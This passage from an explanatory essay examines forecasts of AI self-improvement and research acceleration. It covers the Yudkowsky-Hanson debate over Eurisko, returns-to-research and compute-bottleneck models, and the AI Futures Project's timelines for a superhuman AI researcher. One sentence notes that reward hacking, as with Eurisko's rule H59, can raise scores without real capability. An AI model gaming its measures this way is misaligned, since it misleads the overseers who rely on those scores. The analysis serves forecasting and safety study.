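Anthropic was more cautious in public, stating in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models from July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

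AI can speed up research a lot without being able to replace researchers. Anthropic judged that another of its 2026 models, Claude Opus 5, was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. In the ten-day example, AI makes the project 3.6 times faster while people still do all the work that requires their judgement.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. The argument goes as follows:

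1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of the previous figure.
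3. New improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Allowing for this brings the estimate to about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times. But both figures are far above Kwa's July estimate of 2.5 times, and newer models probably explain only some of the difference.

Cotra's result depends heavily on whether the pace of progress has really doubled. When METR included other companies' models, its figure was only 1.4 times as fast. If that is right and AI is responsible for the whole increase, then under the same assumptions algorithms would have to improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and researchers would have to work about 2.6 to 3.2 times as fast, before any allowance for harder problems. That is close to Kwa's estimate.

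## How do the old limits enter forecasts of self-improving AI?

Cotra inferred how much faster researchers were working from how much faster progress was. Forecasters run much the same calculation in reverse to estimate how quickly AI will improve once it does most of the research itself. That speed depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Lenat had hoped to learn the same thing from Eurisko, which became an early example in the debate.

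### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of Eurisko

In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI system could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. It could even modify the rules that modified its other rules. But he wrote that it "ran out of steam" because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements.

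He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases an average of *k* new ones, the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when *k* is above 1, even if the two values are as close as 0.9994 and 1.0006. His example in software was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster, and can use the time saved to find another 4%, then 0.8%, and so on. The total gain approaches

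0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 25%,

and then the compiler has nothing left to give itself.

Yudkowsky thought Eurisko had the same problem because its edits were either blind or based on simple rules. It lacked what he called "insight", knowledge of a problem's structure that lets people skip most of the search. Lenat could improve Eurisko far more than it could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought an AI system with enough insight would pass the threshold, and he expected its progress to "either flatline or blow up". Steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered very unlikely.

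In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated self-improvement as an economic question about the returns to reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence. He used human evolution as evidence that these returns need not fall steeply, but called the subject an open problem.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation for why Eurisko stalled, which was that it contained too little knowledge. If Lenat was right, a large store of knowledge matters more than a clever design, and an AI system is less likely to improve rapidly by redesigning itself.

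Hanson's better-known argument, that progress comes from many small improvements, was about other cases. One was Douglas Engelbart's team, which invented the computer mouse and planned to use computer tools to build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating its field. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, usually from a large community. He similarly argued that nobody understands a city well enough to redesign it all at once, and he thought the same was true of minds.

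Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had sped up the wrong part of the work. A computer might make someone 20% more productive overall, but only 2% better at the thinking that leads to better computers.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both drew more from Eurisko than the record can support. Yudkowsky's inference holds only if the program stalled because of its own limits, but Lenat stopped working on it in 1984 and left no count of its discoveries over time. Hanson's holds only if Lenat's diagnosis was correct, which nobody tested, and if AI systems acquire knowledge slowly.

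The second assumption has not held up well. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge was as important as Lenat believed. Developers trained language models on ordinary text instead, and a model can absorb more in months of training than Cyc's staff entered in 40 years. But the leading models came from large companies with enormous data centres and many accumulated techniques, which is closer to Hanson's picture of progress than to a small team with one brilliant design.

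### A simple model of the feedback

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder as it succeeds. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much a given amount of computing power can do. Let *R* be the research input. Then

growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

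While people do the research, *R* grows only as companies hire more of them and buy more computers. If AI does the research, better software also means more or better researchers. In the simplest case *R* is proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β).

Growth therefore speeds up if *r* = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

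The table compares two cases with λ = 0.6. In both, the first doubling of *A* takes six months.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one | 7% less | 11% more |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 45 months | 100 months |
| Time for the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 17 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take less than four years if *r* = 1.2, with the pace having doubled by the end, and more than eight years if *r* = 0.8.

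Neither case looks much like AM. Even when *r* is below 1, *A* keeps growing without limit, though more and more slowly. In Yudkowsky's model, by contrast, the total gain has a ceiling when *k* is below 1. A forecaster who hears that "returns are below 1" therefore needs to know which model the speaker means.

The table also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that steady progress is very unlikely, because for the first few years any value of *r* fairly close to 1 produces growth that an observer could mistake for an ordinary exponential trend. He is right that the two cases separate completely over a long enough period. If the equation held forever, the *r* = 1.2 case would reach infinite efficiency after seven and a half years, which is impossible, so *r* must fall at some point.

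### How large is *r*?

Researchers estimate *r* for a field by dividing the number of times its software has doubled in efficiency by the number of times cumulative research effort has doubled. If efficiency doubled 12 times while effort doubled 10 times, *r* is about 1.2.

Researchers at Epoch AI made several estimates of this kind in 2024. For Stockfish, a leading chess program whose development is unusually well documented, they estimated an *r* of about 0.8. For computer vision, their estimate was about 1.4, but much less certain.

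Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used such estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They thought *r* was quite plausibly above 1 for AI software, in which case full automation could lead to accelerating progress even without more computer chips. In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it more likely than not that automation would compress three years of progress into one.

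That range includes both columns of the table, and its lower end is far worse than either. Better data would help, but some of the difficulty is conceptual. Nobody has a good measure of research effort, because one excellent researcher may contribute more than ten average ones. Efficiency is also hard to define when a new model can do things that an old one couldn't do with any amount of computing power. A value of *r* from the past ten years may not apply to the next ten, since the easiest improvements may be gone.

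The model also helps explain a step in Cotra's argument. For *A* to grow at a steady rate *g*, research input has to grow at the rate *g*/*r*. Suppose *r* is 1.2 and software efficiency used to triple each year. Research input then had to grow about 2.5-fold a year. If the pace of software progress doubles, so that efficiency rises ninefold a year, input has to grow about 6.2-fold a year. Cotra points out that the human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate. AI must therefore speed researchers up by more and more just to maintain the new pace.

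So a company could accurately report ever larger gains in its researchers' productivity while its models improved no faster than the year before, because the problems would also be getting harder.

### Does computing power hold research back?

The simple model assumes that research input grows in proportion to AI software. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and improving software doesn't add data centres. If computing power stays fixed while the number of AI researchers multiplies, the researchers may have to wait for their experiments to finish.

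How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more thinking can fully make up for fewer experiments, but if it is below 1, research speed has a ceiling no matter how good the researchers are. The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour and computing power start out equally important and only labour speeds up.

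| Elasticity, σ | Researchers 10 times as fast | Researchers infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |

Cotra's calculation used the last row. In that row, a fixed supply of computing power still lowers *r*, because it halves λ. An *r* of 1.2, calculated on the assumption that both inputs would grow, would fall to 0.6.

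Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the balance between staff and computing power shifted with their relative costs. Their basic model gave a σ of about 2.6, which would mean computing power is not a bottleneck.

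They then made one change, assuming that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the leading models, which have grown enormously. The estimate fell to around zero, which would mean that faster researchers hardly help unless they also get more computing power.

Four companies are a small sample, and the result depends almost entirely on this one assumption. But the assumption helps explain the disagreement. If a method that works in a small model nearly always works in a large one, researchers can run thousands of cheap experiments, but if it often fails, they need a few very expensive ones.

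Davidson had already argued in 2025 that people overestimate the computing power bottleneck. Researchers with limited compute can choose better experiments, run smaller ones, or stop early when a result is clear. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. He thought estimates of σ from other industries, which imply a ceiling of around six times the current speed, were probably too pessimistic for AI.

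Some evidence now comes from inside a company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic, which he says found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

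Even the full evidence might not settle the question yet. In Cotra's figures, researchers work ten times as fast and algorithms improve two to three times as fast. This makes the first row of the table unlikely but fits the other three about equally well. Those three differ greatly in how much further research could speed up, but the difference becomes obvious only when researchers are much more than ten times as fast.

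### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that something close to this scenario now looks likely.

Their main milestone is a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company reaches it, roughly, when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They all expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

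The biggest reason for the change was METR's finding about Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a speedup this large less than a 4% chance by November.

They used several methods to turn the finding into a date.

| Method | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
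|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each gain in benchmark scores | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

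The full model goes back to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It first estimates when AI will fully automate coding, then how quickly AI acquires research taste, and finally how fast progress becomes when AI does all the research. Coding ability and computing power determine how many experiments researchers can run. Research taste determines how much they learn from each one, so

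research progress = number of experiments × average value of an experiment.

Research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, is especially valuable when computing power is limited. An AI system that only writes code faster is soon held back by that limit, while one that chooses experiments twice as well gets twice as much from the same chips.

Research taste is also the part of the forecast with the least direct evidence. In a typical run of the model that matched METR's finding, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher at the company by September 2026, but this estimate comes largely from the overall pace of progress. By contrast, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned good ideas because of badly chosen tests. Both results could be right, since Anthropic has stronger models and much more computing power. Still, a forecast that depends on taste would be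 more convincing if taste were measured directly.

The methods in the table agree fairly well, partly because most of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own reports. If AI is speeding up progress less than METR estimates, several of the dates would move later together. The last method is the most sensitive, because it discards more than 96% of the model's runs and keeps only the few that fit the new finding.

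The group's forecasts have also changed a lot in a year. Its December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the group assumed smaller speedups before full automation. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's central estimate for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only a slight further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had been unhappy relying on METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete, because nobody knew what task length would correspond to full automation. They began using the speedup that AI gives programmers instead. Then METR's finding contradicted the assumption about small early speedups, and the forecast dates moved again.

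The authors deserve credit for publishing these changes and saying that their model was wrong. But they have not worked out why, and a model that missed such a large change within three months may also be wrong about what comes next.

### The sceptical forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are probably the most influential sceptics. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Even with better AI models, it takes time for companies to reorganize their work, for regulators to approve new uses, and for people to trust a system enough to give it important decisions.

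In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*.

The forecasts disagree partly because they are about different things, though, with one concerned with the speed of AI research and the other with the speed of change in the wider economy. An AI company can adopt its own systems for research much faster than a hospital can adopt them, since it needs no outside approval and its staff understand the technology. AI research could therefore speed up dramatically while most of the economy changed slowly. The sceptical forecast is strongest about the wider economy. It would apply to AI research only if the same kinds of delay also affected work inside AI companies, for instance because human managers had to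 review what the AI systems did.

### How accurate have forecasts been?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months.

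Todd, for example, underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and he expected a score of 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

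Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something halfway between it and the old one. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. On an exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can become high ones surprisingly quickly.

*AI 2027* has done well by comparison, even though many people considered it extreme. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress they could measure was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Some predictions were too low. The scenario had its leading company earning revenue at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

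This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI progress will soon slow, but it is weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating. Most of the predictions Todd scored were about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, which are relatively easy to measure, and few were about research taste. Forecasters can also underestimate a steady trend, so their errors do not show that *r* is above 1. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted too.

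### Where the early programs' limits appear in the models

Most of the explanations for the early plateaus have some counterpart in these models.

| Limit in the early programs | Closest quantity in a forecast |
|---|---|
| Good candidates became rarer as AM went on | β, how quickly improvements get harder to find |
| Processors working in parallel would repeat or waste effort | λ, how much extra research helps |
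| The programs could not judge which results were worth pursuing | Research taste, and the cost of experiments |
| The computers were too small | The computing power available for experiments, and σ |
| Lenat did part of the work | The share of research that AI has automated |
| The programs knew too little | The starting level of *A* |

AM's falling hit rate is the clearest match. By Lenat's count, AM had 125 acceptable concepts after trying 200 and 154 after trying 500. In other words, trying 2.5 times as many candidates gave it only 1.23 times as many good concepts. Treating these as research input and software level gives a very rough

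*r* = log 1.23 / log 2.5 ≈ 0.23,

which is below even the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. A count of concepts is not a measure of how well AM could search, so the number is only an illustration. It does show how steep a decline has to be before growth in this model starts to look like a plateau.

Lenat's estimate that 20 processors would make AM about three times as fast implies a λ of roughly 0.37, and the more generous figure of seven times implies roughly 0.65.

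Limits on judgement enter these forecasts in two ways. Poor taste lowers the value of the average experiment, and an unreliable test means that researchers need more experiments to reach the same conclusion. The AI Futures Model assumes that taste improves smoothly as models get better. Lenat's experience suggests that judgement may improve quickly where results are easy to check and slowly elsewhere, and a single number for taste would not show that difference.

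The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher accounts for Lenat's contribution surprisingly well. It depends on whether a company could do without its human researchers, and Lenat never reported such a test for Eurisko. A high share of automated tasks would not show that the company could do without them. Lenat's morning reviews took up a small fraction of the hours that went into the fleet designs, yet he credited himself with 60% of the win.

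Some of the old problems have no good counterpart in these forecasts. One is the failure of Haase's closure condition. No amount of extra searching would have let AM apply Canonize to the numbers it had created, but the feedback equation assumes that enough additional effort will always produce another improvement. A forecaster could represent a failure of closure as a sudden jump in β, but past data would not show when to expect one.

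The equation also assumes that *A* reflects real capability. But reward hacking can raise a system's score without making it more capable, as happened with Eurisko's rule H59. A forecast that extrapolates from benchmark scores would count such gains as real, and could then predict a speedup in research that never happens.

### Should a few old programs change a forecast?

Eurisko's stall was not a surprising result. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that *r* is above 1 for modern AI. If it is, they might think a program as weak as Eurisko would still have stalled 95% of the time. If it isn't, the figure might be 99%. Learning that Eurisko stalled then lowers the 50% to

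0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 49%.

These inputs are invented, but any reasonable choice would give a similar result, because nearly everyone would expect a 1980s program with a few hundred rules to stop improving. Yudkowsky likewise wrote that its failure should not be very surprising.

Many failures are not much more informative than a few if they share a cause. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, noted that attempts to build a system that could keep improving itself had failed consistently for half a century, and that critics had named the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". But those attempts were not independent, because they all used computers that were tiny by today's standards and none could learn from a large share of human writing.

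The AI Futures Project changed its forecast so much in response to METR's assessment because it had considered such a result very unlikely and because the assessment concerns the systems in question. Evidence about AM and Eurisko is much less useful for predicting dates.

The early programs are more useful for deciding what else to measure. Lenat's best evidence that AM was running down came from counting good concepts over a run, while the program was still producing new concepts. An AI company could similarly count the research ideas that still work in full-size models and record the computing power used to find each one. If the computing power needed per idea rose faster than AI reduced it, *r* would be falling, perhaps well before benchmark scores showed any slowdown.
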